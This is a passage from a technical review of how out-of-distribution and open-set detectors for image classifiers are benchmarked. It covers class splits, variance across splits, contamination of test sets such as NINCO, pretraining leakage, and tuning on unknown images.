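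Some of the resulting groups are surprising. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, house numbers and two collections of scenes fall into the middle group, while a third collection of scenes, Places365, falls into the far group. For a TinyImageNet classifier, the first two scene collections fall into the near group, and house numbers are the only dataset in the far group. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that the choice of CLIP model and the clustering settings can affect the groups. Distances between CLIP representations may also reflect both what pictures show and how they look.

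Far unknowns aren't always easier to detect than near ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and found that MLS had an AUROC of 83.3 percent on house numbers, 77.7 on CIFAR-10 and 73.5 on random noise. In published results, outlier exposure scored highest on noise, at 95.7 percent, followed by 86.9 on house numbers and 75.7 on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues suggest that detecting new classes and detecting other changes may require different, possibly unrelated solutions.

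Urrea-Castaño and colleagues got a similar result. They report the share of unknown images that a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 5 percent of known ones, which is 100 percent minus FPR95. One of their detectors measures the distance from the network's internal features for an image to the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' spread. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its FPR95 was 81 percent on handwritten digits but 59 percent on CIFAR-10. The network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many objects like those in CIFAR-10, and this may have made the CIFAR-10 images easier to separate.

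### What the detector responds to

New classes also look different from the training classes, so a high score on a class split doesn't show that the detector recognises new kinds of object. Vaze and colleagues raise this objection to the standard tasks, particularly CIFAR+10, where the classifier learns four kinds of vehicle and must then reject animals such as bees and porcupines.

Small sets of broad classes also leave it unclear what should count as new. Suppose a classifier has learned only two classes, one from pictures of Labradors and the other from pictures of British Shorthair cats. A poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds but known if they are dogs and cats, and the training images fit both descriptions. Vaze and colleagues argue that a dataset of 100 bird species leaves much less doubt, because the classifier has many examples of how one species differs from another. They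 use such datasets mainly for this reason, not for their difficulty.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests how much the source of the images can matter. They randomly divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 known classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 unknown ones (CIFAR-20). They trained networks on CIFAR-80 and tested MSP and ODIN on CIFAR-20 and on images from other sources. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for DenseNet, a type of network.

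| Unknown images | MSP | ODIN | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 (held-out classes) | 84.1 | 81.1 | 3.0 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 72.9 | 22.7 | 50.2 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 84.4 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 84.9 | 45.9 | 39.0 |
| Uniform random noise | 100.0 | 0.9 | 99.1 |

MSP detects the held-out classes and the shrunk TinyImageNet images about equally well, with AUROCs of 76.6 and 76.8 percent and FPR95s of 84.1 and 84.4 percent. ODIN raises AUROC to 91.7 percent on TinyImageNet but to only 77.8 percent on the held-out classes. A general difference in difficulty can't easily explain this gap, since MSP performs about equally well on both. ODIN seems to detect some difference between datasets that is largely missing when the images come from the same dataset.

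Liang and colleagues also measured the statistical distance between datasets, calculated from the images rather than their class labels. CIFAR-20 was much closer to CIFAR-80 than the other datasets were to their known classes. Across datasets, ODIN tended to do better when the distance was larger. Cropped photographs, which show only a small part of a scene, tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than shrunk ones, and ODIN rejected more of them. These results fit the view that ODIN relies on low-level differences, but they don't prove it, because the datasets also contain different objects.

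ODIN slightly improved detection of the held-out classes for all three networks. For two of them, FPR95 fell from 80.4 to 78.3 percent and from 82.4 to 78.4 percent. But all three networks used the same random split, so holding out a different set of 20 classes might have given a larger or smaller gain. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings separately for each source of unknown images, using 1,000 images from that source. Someone without such images would probably see smaller improvements.

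A detector that relies on low-level differences can still be useful. If a factory's unknown inputs all come from a broken camera, the detector can reject them by their noise, even if it can't tell objects apart. But cross-dataset results are a poor guide to how well a detector will reject new objects photographed by the same camera. For that purpose, ODIN's FPR95 of 81.1 percent on CIFAR-20 is far more informative than its 22.7 percent on TinyImageNet crops.

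### Do the same methods win on both kinds of test?

The ranking of methods may carry over from one kind of test to another even if the size of an improvement doesn't. Wang and colleagues compared six cross-dataset tests with four class splits and found that the ranking usually does carry over, but their individual results are more mixed. They averaged each result over five runs. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, for four detection scores with ordinary training.

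| Detection score | Cross-dataset tests | Class splits |
|---|---|---|
| GODIN | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Energy | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| MLS | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| MSP | 93.4 | 88.9 |

GODIN is a version of ODIN that learns some of its settings. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_i) over all logits z_i. When one logit is much larger than the others, this sum is almost equal to its largest term, so energy and MLS usually give similar results.

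Energy, MLS and MSP rank in the same order on the cross-dataset tests and the class splits. GODIN has by far the best average on the cross-dataset tests but is worse than MSP on the class splits. Choosing a detector by its cross-dataset results would therefore mean picking GODIN, the worst of these four at rejecting held-out classes.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 detection scores or combinations of techniques with this training. The correlation between their ranks on the two kinds of test is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It falls to 0.68 without the two methods that do badly on both. Cross-dataset tests are therefore reasonable for ruling out poor methods but less reliable for choosing among good ones.

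The way a network is trained can also affect the two tests differently, so a study that uses only class splits can miss a drop in cross-dataset performance. When Wang and colleagues trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, the average AUROC of MLS fell from 94.4 to 86.6 percent on the cross-dataset tests but rose slightly on the class splits, from 90.3 to 90.7 percent. The AUROC of MSP fell from 93.4 to 87.8 percent on the cross-dataset tests and barely changed on the class splits.

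The ranking of detectors can also change between class splits. Vaze and colleagues compared MLS with ARPL+, an improved version of a method that trains the network to keep known classes away from points representing "everything else". MLS led by 4.8 points of AUROC on the easy bird species (88.3 against 83.5 percent), while ARPL+ led by 0.6 points on the easy ImageNet classes.

### The number of known classes

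Talur and colleagues' experiment with chatbot intents suggests that detection gets harder as the number of known classes grows. The number may also affect which detector works best. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on classifiers for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, its 100 ordinary classes, and TinyImageNet (200 classes). With a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and MLS were consistently among the best detectors for near unknowns. As the number of classes grew and the unknowns became more distant, detectors based on the geometry of the network's internal features did better. One such detector estimates how far an image is from the boundary between two classes, and another compares the image with typical features of the known classes.

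Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times on the same image (50 times here), randomly switches off some of its units each time, and combines the results into a final score. They compared the best results with and without this technique on eight datasets of unknown images.

| Known classes | Datasets on which Monte Carlo dropout was better |
|---|---|
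| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 8 |
| 20 (CIFAR-100 categories) | 4 of 8 |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 4 of 8 |
| 200 (TinyImageNet) | 8 of 8 |

One study concludes that Monte Carlo dropout becomes more useful as the number of classes grows. The evidence is suggestive, but the datasets differ in more than the number of classes. TinyImageNet, for example, has different images from CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class. The two versions of CIFAR-100 are the closest to a controlled comparison because they come from the same collection of images, and one has five times as many classes as the other. Monte Carlo dropout was better on half of the unknown datasets for both versions, and many of the differences were small.

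Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used a metric based on how often a system accepts inputs it gets wrong, rather than AUROC or FPR95. Their unknown images all came from other datasets, so it is unclear whether the same pattern would appear on held-out classes. A better test would fix a set of unknown classes from one dataset, train classifiers on increasing numbers of the remaining classes, and keep the total number of training images constant.

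Another claim is that MLS should outperform MSP by a wider margin when there are many classes. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite an earlier explanation. If a classifier is trained on many similar classes, it may divide its probability among several of them even when the image is familiar. For example, a photograph of a dog of a known breed might have logits of 10 for one breed and 9.8 for another, with all the rest far lower. Its MSP is only 0.55, which suggests an unknown image, but its MLS is still 10.

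Whether a detector benefits from a larger number of known classes seems to depend on what it has to reject. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results, with 1,000 known classes, MSP and MLS had almost the same AUROC on both the easy unknown classes (80.2 and 80.3 percent) and the hard ones (75.0 and 75.1 percent). MLS had a clear advantage only in detecting a change in appearance. Its AUROC on paintings, drawings and other artistic versions of known classes was 86.7 percent, against 80.5 percent for MSP.

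### Spread between random splits

Random splits of one dataset vary in difficulty even when they have the same number of known classes, so the usual five splits may be too few to measure a small improvement. On CIFAR-10, the method of Neal and colleagues scored 2.2 AUROC points higher than MSP, but the standard deviation across the five splits was 3.8 points for both methods.

Whether the gain is convincing depends on how the methods' results vary together. If both methods use the same splits, a difficult split will tend to lower both scores, and most of its effect will cancel out when the tester subtracts one from the other. If each method has its own splits, one may simply get easier classes. With n splits, a standard deviation of s for each method and a correlation of r between their scores, the standard error of the average difference is

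SE = s√(2(1 − r)/n).

The standard error of the 2.2-point gain depends on r, the correlation between the two methods' scores across splits. If each method uses independent splits, r is 0 and the standard error is 2.4 points, which is more than the gain. If the methods share their splits and r is 0.9, the standard error is 0.8 points. With only five splits, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the gain would be significant only if r were about 0.9 or higher. Readers can't calculate r because Neal and colleagues give the average and standard deviation for each method but not the difference on each split. A paper could easily solve this problem by listing the results for every split.

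The spread also depends on the classifier. Vaze and colleagues trained their networks for longer and found a standard deviation of 1.3 points for MSP on CIFAR-10, about a third of the earlier figure. On TinyImageNet, the standard deviation was 1.4 points for AUROC but 4.8 for the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The classes in some random sets of 20 are evidently much easier to tell apart than those in others, but this had less effect on how well the detector separated the 20 classes from the other 180.

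These standard deviations reflect randomness in training as well as the choice of classes. Training a network twice on the same classes can give different results because the starting values and the order of the training images vary. A tester can separate the two sources by training several networks on each split. The variation among networks trained on the same classes measures the effect of training, and any further variation between splits comes from the classes and the sample of test images.

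Reporting a single split doesn't show how much scores vary between splits, and it makes it easier to select a favourable result, deliberately or by accident. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the best of five random splits will on average be 4.4 points above the true mean, which is twice the gain that Neal and colleagues reported.

### Comparing results across papers

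Results can be paired only if the methods were tested on the same splits, and published comparisons often combine results from several papers. Vaze and colleagues ran their experiments on splits from Chen and colleagues, but their comparison tables also include results that other researchers reported for their own methods. On CIFAR-10, one of these methods, OpenHybrid, has an AUROC of 95.0 percent, against 93.6 for MLS. The 1.4-point gap is about the size of the standard deviation between splits, so it could come from the choice of classes if OpenHybrid was tested on different ones.

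Differences in such tables can come from how the classifier was trained as well as from the split. Vaze and colleagues improved the training and raised the AUROC of MSP on CIFAR-10 from the published 67.7 percent to 90.1 percent. That gain of 22.4 points is nearly six times the standard deviation that Neal and colleagues found.

Papers also describe the classes in CIFAR+10 differently. Vaze and colleagues list a bicycle as an example of an unknown class, although the original protocol allows only animals. A bicycle is much more like a car or truck than a bee is, so it could be harder to reject. Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the known and unknown classes for each split, as Vaze and colleagues did for the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and by rerunning older methods on the same splits.

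### Cross-validation over classes

Five independent random splits don't hold out every class equally often. In five CIFAR-10 splits with four unknown classes each, any given class has an 8 percent chance of never being unknown. A tester could instead arrange the five splits so that each of the ten classes is unknown exactly twice. This takes no extra training and stops the average from depending on which classes were unknown most often, though it still depends on which classes are grouped together as unknown.

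Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose a more formal procedure based on cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into several parts, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. This causes a problem for detectors that train on examples of things to reject. If images of one unknown class appear in several folds, the detector trains on some of them and is tested on others, so the class is no longer unknown at test time.

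The DCV-ROOD method divides known and unknown classes into folds differently. Every fold contains images of every known class, in the same proportions, while all the images of an unknown class go into a single fold. Suppose there are 10 known classes, 20 unknown classes and five folds. In each round, the classifier trains on four fifths of the images from the known classes, and a detector that needs examples of unknown inputs can also use 16 of the unknown classes. The test uses the remaining fifth of the known images and the other four unknown classes.

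Urrea-Castaño and colleagues add a step for datasets whose classes belong to broader categories. They make a fixed share of the classes in every category unknown. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of five classes each, so a share of 40 percent would make two classes in each category unknown and leave three known. Every unknown class then has similar classes among the known ones, which makes the test harder than a typical random split. If whole categories were unknown, the detector might only have to separate fish from vehicles. The method also spreads the unknown classes from each category across the folds, so that no fold contains only one kind of thing.

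Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked their method against 100 random repetitions of each experiment. They tested eight detectors on 11 pairs of known and unknown data and ran the cross-validation ten times. When two detectors differed significantly over the 100 repetitions, they also differed significantly in an average of 9.2 of the ten cross-validation runs for AUROC, and 9.8 for the share of unknown images caught at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. When two detectors did not differ significantly over the repetitions, they still did in an average of 0.9 of the ten runs for AUROC and 2.0 for the share of unknown images caught.

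This is good evidence that cross-validation can replace many random repetitions once a tester has decided which classes are known, but it is little evidence about the effect of that decision. DCV-ROOD fixes the known and unknown classes once and then makes folds within each group, so a class never changes from known to unknown. Only one of the 11 pairs was a class split of a single dataset. To measure how much results vary between class splits, a tester would have to repeat the whole procedure with different known classes, which takes another full set of training runs each time.

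When a detector doesn't train on the unknown classes, measuring their effect alone takes less computation. The tester can score every unknown class with one trained classifier and calculate a separate AUROC for each. If these AUROCs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of their average is about 4 points for four randomly chosen unknown classes and about 1.1 points for 50. A test with only a few unknown classes can therefore give an uncertain result even if it includes thousands of images of each.

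## When held-out classes are not really unknown

A class split is a fair test only if the unknown images contain no objects from known classes and neither the classifier nor the detector has already learned from the unknown classes. Both conditions often fail. Known objects in the unknown images usually make a detector look worse than it is, and earlier exposure to the unknown classes usually makes it look better.

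### Known objects in unknown images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the test sets that researchers use as unknown images for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from any of the 1,000 known classes, including in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7 percent of any sample. The table shows how many of the remaining images contained a known object.

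| Test set | Source of the "unknown" images | Images with a known object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of place | 59.5 |
| Species | 1,316 species from a nature website | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy (Semantic Shift Benchmark) | 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6 |
| COOD | filtered ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1 |
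| 360 open-set classes | classes dropped from an older ImageNet contest | 26.9 |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images chosen to be difficult | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | web photographs checked by people | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for a share near 50 percent. This is too imprecise to rank the worst sets exactly, but precise enough to show the scale of the problem.

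Some of these images come from classes that overlap with a known class. Places has a class for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. In other images, the labelled class is unknown, but an object from a known class also appears, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the first categorical contamination and the second incidental contamination.

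Categorical contamination is common in test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, a collection of 21,843 classes that includes the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. Removing those 1,000 leaves many classes that are broader or narrower versions of them. The Semantic Shift Benchmark treats the rainbow lorikeet as unknown, although "lorikeet" is a known class. Checking the category tree doesn't catch every overlap. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

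Splitting the classes of a single dataset avoids most categorical contamination, as long as those classes don't overlap, but incidental contamination can remain. In one ImageNet split by Palechor and colleagues, the known classes are dogs and the unknown classes are non-animals, so a photograph of a sofa with a dog on it could count as unknown.

### How contamination limits the scores

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 "unknown" images show a known class, and that their scores are distributed like those of ordinary known images. A perfect detector scores the other 900 images below every known image, so it correctly orders 90 percent of the pairs of one known and one "unknown" image. It orders the remaining 10 percent correctly half the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 instead of 1. The threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images also accepts about 95 of the 100 known-class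 images labeled "unknown", so the FPR95 is 9.5 percent instead of 0.

The effect on FPR95 is much larger if unknown images are the positive group. To detect 950 of the 1,000, the detector must reject all 900 genuine unknowns and 50 of the 100 contaminated images. That threshold also rejects half of the ordinary known images, so FPR95 is 50 percent.

For an imperfect detector with a true AUROC of A and a true FPR95 of F, contamination of a share c of the unknown images gives

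measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + c/2,

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)F + 0.95c.

The table applies the same reasoning to a perfect detector at several levels of contamination.

| Contaminated share | AUROC | FPR95, known images positive | FPR95, unknown images positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (iNaturalist plants) | 0.99 | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 50% |
| 41.6% (SSB-hard) | 0.79 | 39.5% | 88% |
| 59.5% (Places) | 0.70 | 56.5% | 92% |

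These limits depend on the assumption that contaminated images score like ordinary known ones, which isn't quite true. For SSB-easy, with 53.4 percent contamination, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of 73.3 percent, but Wang and colleagues measured 80.3 percent for MLS. The contaminated images must therefore score lower, on average, than ordinary known images. This is plausible because the known object is often small, partly hidden or in the background.

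Contamination may also have reduced the measured gap between easy and hard unknown classes. The AUROC of MLS was only 5.2 points lower on SSB-hard than on SSB-easy, but SSB-easy is more contaminated. If, for illustration, MLS had an AUROC of 65 percent on the contaminated images in both sets, its AUROC on the clean images would be about 98 percent for SSB-easy and 82 percent for SSB-hard, a gap of about 16 points.

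### Why better detectors lose more

A classifier that recognises a known object in the background gives the image a high score, and the test counts this as an error. A weaker classifier may miss the object and give a low score, which counts as a correct rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, identified the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image. An older convolutional network, ResNet-50, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image.

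If every detector accepted the same share of contaminated images, contamination would shrink the differences between detectors without changing their order. The order can change when a better detector accepts more of these images. Suppose detector A accepts 10 percent of genuine unknowns and 90 percent of contaminated images, while detector B accepts 15 percent and 40 percent. If 10 percent of the held-out images are contaminated, A's measured false-positive rate is 18 percent and B's is 17.5 percent, so B looks slightly better.

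Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples and retested MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from the nearest class average. Cleaning Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. Cleaning Places lowered it by 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector, more than 85 percent of the apparent false positives on Species contained an object from a known class.

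Bitterwolf and colleagues define an unknown image as one with no known object anywhere in it. The flying fox photograph doesn't meet that definition, but a system for naming main subjects should arguably reject it, because the flying fox is its main subject. The right answer depends on the application, which is a good reason to leave the photograph out of a general test.

### How NINCO was built

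Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that software can't do the cleaning, because a program able to find every known object in a difficult test set would already solve the problem that the test is meant to pose. They therefore built a new test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), by hand:

1. They chose candidate classes that were varied, difficult and outside all 1,000 known classes, checking definitions in dictionaries, Wikipedia and biological classifications.
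2. They looked at every image in each class. A vision transformer's five most likely known classes appeared next to the image as a reminder of what to look for.
3. They removed any image with a visible or partly visible known object, along with all ambiguous cases.
4. They also removed images that didn't show the labelled class, such as photographs of an animal's tracks.

They interpreted the known classes broadly. ImageNet's orangutan class includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but it also has the plain keyword "orangutan", so they excluded Sumatran orangutans too. They kept the northern elephant seal as a held-out class because it is biologically distinct from the known class "sea lion".

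NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, of which 35 come from Species, seven from a food dataset and the rest from six other kinds of source. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting FPR95 for each class as well as the average, because it varies enormously between classes. Their best combination of network and detector had an average FPR95 of 27.5 percent, but it accepted as in-distribution 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84 percent of donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels.

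They also supply 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, and suggest counting a detector as failing a set if its FPR95 exceeds 10 percent. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed badly on these sets. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white or grey image as in-distribution. A broken or covered camera could easily produce such images.

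Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on older test sets. For the vision transformer, the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, moves from sixth place to second. Cleaning is only one possible reason, since NINCO also contains different classes. A clean test can still be too easy. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on their set of mislabelled ImageNet images, and the detectors accepted far more of those than of NINCO's images.

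Someone who can't clean a whole test set can inspect a few hundred random images, report the share that is contaminated and recompute the scores without the contaminated images. The sample has to be random because inspecting only the images that a favoured detector accepted would remove the errors wrongly counted against it but leave those wrongly counted against its competitors.

### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

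Networks often train on a large general collection of images before they train on the known classes. If this pretraining includes the unknown classes, the network may learn features that identify them. A network pretrained to tell fur seals from sea lions could keep some of that ability after further training on classes that include sea lions but not fur seals.

Vaze and colleagues found a possible case of this problem in their ImageNet test. AUROC generally rose with a classifier's accuracy on the known classes, but a vision transformer did not follow this trend on either the easy or the hard unknown classes. The transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, including classes from the "unknown" sets. But MLP-Mixer, another network in the comparison, had the same kind of pretraining, and they don't mention it as an exception.

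The transformer's design alone is unlikely to be the explanation. As part of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K and found no noticeable advantage over ResNet-50. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a more direct comparison between networks of the same design trained with and without ImageNet-21K. The table shows each network's average FPR95 on NINCO's classes, in percent, with MSP and with the best detector for that network.

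| Network | ImageNet-21K pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | no | 81.1 | 69.5 | 57.1 |
| Vision transformer | yes | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| ConvNeXt | no | 84.4 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt | yes | 86.3 | 47.2 | 40.5 |
| DeiT3 (a transformer) | no | 85.1 | 67.3 | 56.9 |
| DeiT3 (a transformer) | yes | 86.7 | 61.8 | 47.7 |

Pretraining helps, but the reason may be that the networks were trained on images of the unknown classes, or that more varied images might improve their features in general. To separate the two explanations, Bitterwolf and colleagues identified which NINCO classes overlap with ImageNet-21K. If the overlap explained the improvement, pretraining should help more on those classes than on the others. They found no substantial difference.

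That is evidence against a large leak, but the comparison has only 64 classes, and the overlapping and non-overlapping ones may differ in difficulty. Even some networks without the extra pretraining gave quite different results on the two groups. A class with no exact match in ImageNet-21K may also be closely related to classes in it.

Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as unknown. A vision transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K labelled 92 percent of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6 percent as sea lions. Yet the Mahalanobis detector, used with a pretrained transformer, accepted 98 percent of the same animals as known. Either the later training discarded the distinction between fur seals and sea lions or the detector didn't use it.

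The simplest remedy is to pretrain on different data. Classifiers for birds, cars or aircraft usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but some ImageNet classes overlap with those datasets. Vaze and colleagues therefore pretrained on Places, a collection of scene images, using a method that needs no labels. Some of those images probably contain birds or cars, so this reduces exposure without ruling it out, but the network isn't trained to identify bird species or car or aircraft models during pretraining.

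### Held-out classes and foundation models

Changing the pretraining isn't practical for foundation models, large general-purpose networks that others adapt to their own tasks. The training data of a model such as CLIP probably includes almost any common object that a tester could hold out, so Luo and colleagues decide separately for each model what counts as unknown. If the training data isn't public, the tester can't check whether it includes a held-out class.

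This is arguably leakage, because held-out classes are supposed to represent things that nobody could include in training. A food classifier built on CLIP may reject held-out donuts partly because CLIP has learned what donuts look like. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it handles a product invented next year.

However, a system built on CLIP still has CLIP's pretraining when people use it. Many inputs outside its class list will show ordinary things that were common in the pretraining data, such as a picture of a dog sent to a food classifier. Testing a network trained from scratch would provide little evidence of how the CLIP-based system handles these inputs.

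Exposure to held-out classes hasn't made them easy to detect so far. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CLIP without further training, by comparing each image with the names of the known classes. The larger of their two versions had an average FPR95 of 67.1 percent on NINCO, against 62.1 percent for the best detector on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was substantially better than an ImageNet-1K classifier with the same network design on far unknowns, but their comparison on near unknowns was inconclusive. DINOv2 was better on both once they had trained a final classification layer on top of it. However, its features did little to separate held-out classes in the narrow datasets of Yang, Kar and colleagues.

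The way the detector works helps explain CLIP's weak results. It compares a picture of a donut only with the names of known classes, such as "bagel", and doesn't use what the model has learned about the word "donut". A detector could also compare the picture with the names of other things and reject it if one of them fits better. This could be very effective in practice, but if a tester took those names from the list of unknown classes, the detector would be told in advance which classes to reject.

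Whether pretraining makes a class split misleading depends on the inputs the system will face. If these are common objects outside the class list, the test is fair with a pretrained model. If they are new products, rare defects or private data, the tester needs unknown images that are unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, such as the pictures Krumpl and colleagues took with a prototype sorting machine. The tester can include both kinds of unknown image and report their results separately. Comparisons between detectors are safer when all use the same pretrained network, because differences in score then can't come from differences in pretraining data.

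### Tuning on the unknown images

A detector can also receive information about the unknown images through its settings. ODIN's two settings are the temperature (a constant that divides the logits) and the size of the change it makes to each image. Liang and colleagues tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 sizes, and used the one with the lowest FPR95 on their 1,000 tuning images from each source.

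The test images were different from the ones used to tune ODIN, so it couldn't score well by fitting the quirks of particular images. But its settings were suited to the kind of unknown image in the test.

Liang and colleagues say the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant, and support this by tuning on one source and testing on another. The table shows some of their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the FPR95 for the least suitable of the seven tuning sources they tried.

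| Network | Unknown test images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the same source | ODIN, tuned on the worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 45.6 | 25.5 | 32.9 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.0 | 21.8 | 31.3 |

ODIN beats MSP in every row, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from tuning on the right source. But the choice of source matters more than they suggest. FPR95 doubles in the second row, and in the last row ODIN's advantage over MSP shrinks from 13.2 points to 3.7.

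All of those unknown images came from other datasets or were random noise. Held-out classes need very different settings. For a DenseNet trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for all five sets of photographs from other datasets. For the 20 held-out classes it was 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, and the best image change was the smallest non-zero size tested. ODIN with a temperature of 1 and no image change is the same as MSP, so tuning on held-out classes had made the two methods almost identical. This helps to explain why ODIN gained so little on those classes.

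OpenOOD v1.5 prevents this kind of tuning by requiring different classes for validation and testing. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 test images from known classes and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test. They choose each detector's settings by AUROC on these images. For ImageNet, they set aside 5,000 images from known classes and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The table shows AUROC, in percent, under these rules.

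| Known classes | MSP, near unknowns | ODIN, near unknowns | MSP, far unknowns | ODIN, far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 90.1 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 74.8 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

ODIN is worse than MSP on near unknowns in all four tests. In the original paper, ODIN was slightly better with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown ones (89.8 against 89.0 percent). The networks and training also differ, so tuning may not be the whole reason.

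The rules don't remove every hint about the test. TinyImageNet supplies both validation images and near unknowns for the CIFAR tests, and OpenImage-O supplies both validation images and far unknowns for ImageNet. The validation and test classes differ, but their images come from the same source, and ODIN is sensitive to the source. The benchmark also includes SSB-hard, which is 41.6 percent contaminated, so even a perfect detector might score well below 100 percent on near unknowns.

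### Training on outliers that resemble the test

Outlier exposure trains the network to give every known class the same probability on extra images, called outliers. This gives the network much more information than tuning does. If the outliers include the unknown test classes, the task becomes ordinary classification with one extra category. Zhang and colleagues report that the outlier and test classes overlapped in this way in the first version of OpenOOD.

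Even without shared classes, the outliers can closely resemble the test images. For their small tests, Wang and colleagues used 300,000 outliers from Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, after removing any that belonged to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes. But both CIFAR datasets also come from Tiny Images, so the outliers showed the network what other pictures from that collection look like. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs. The table shows the AUROC of MLS, in percent, on four class splits.

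| Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Tiny Images | 96.3 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 80.2 |
| YFCC-15M | 90.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 81.4 |

Compared with training without outliers, using outliers from Tiny Images raises AUROC on all three CIFAR splits, while using Flickr photographs from YFCC-15M lowers it. On TinyImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet, neither set makes much difference. This pattern fits the view that outlier exposure needs outliers similar to the test images. But the drop with YFCC-15M may have another cause. If the photographs included known classes such as cars and dogs, the training would have taught the network to be unsure about them.

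Flickr photographs worked much better as outliers on cross-dataset tests. They gave an average AUROC of 97.6 percent across the six tests with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, one point below Tiny Images and well above the result without outliers. A method can do well on these tests with either set of outliers, but its results on the CIFAR class splits depend on which set it uses.

Wang and colleagues also measured the similarity directly, by finding the outliers closest to each unknown image in the network's internal features and averaging the distances. Detection was better on test sets closer to the outliers. On its own this is only a correlation, because test sets also differ in difficulty, but the results of changing the outliers support the same explanation.

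Suitable outliers are harder to find for large and varied sets of known classes. When scenes from Places were used as outliers, the AUROC of MLS rose from 80.3 to 82.4 percent on the easy ImageNet classes but fell from 94.0 to 91.0 percent on the easy car classes. With outliers from YFCC-15M, the AUROC fell on both, to 79.4 percent on ImageNet and 84.0 percent on cars.

OpenOOD v1.5 requires outlier classes to differ from both the test classes and the validation classes. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that aren't in TinyImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. They provide no outliers for ImageNet-1K, partly because images that don't overlap with the test data are hard to find.

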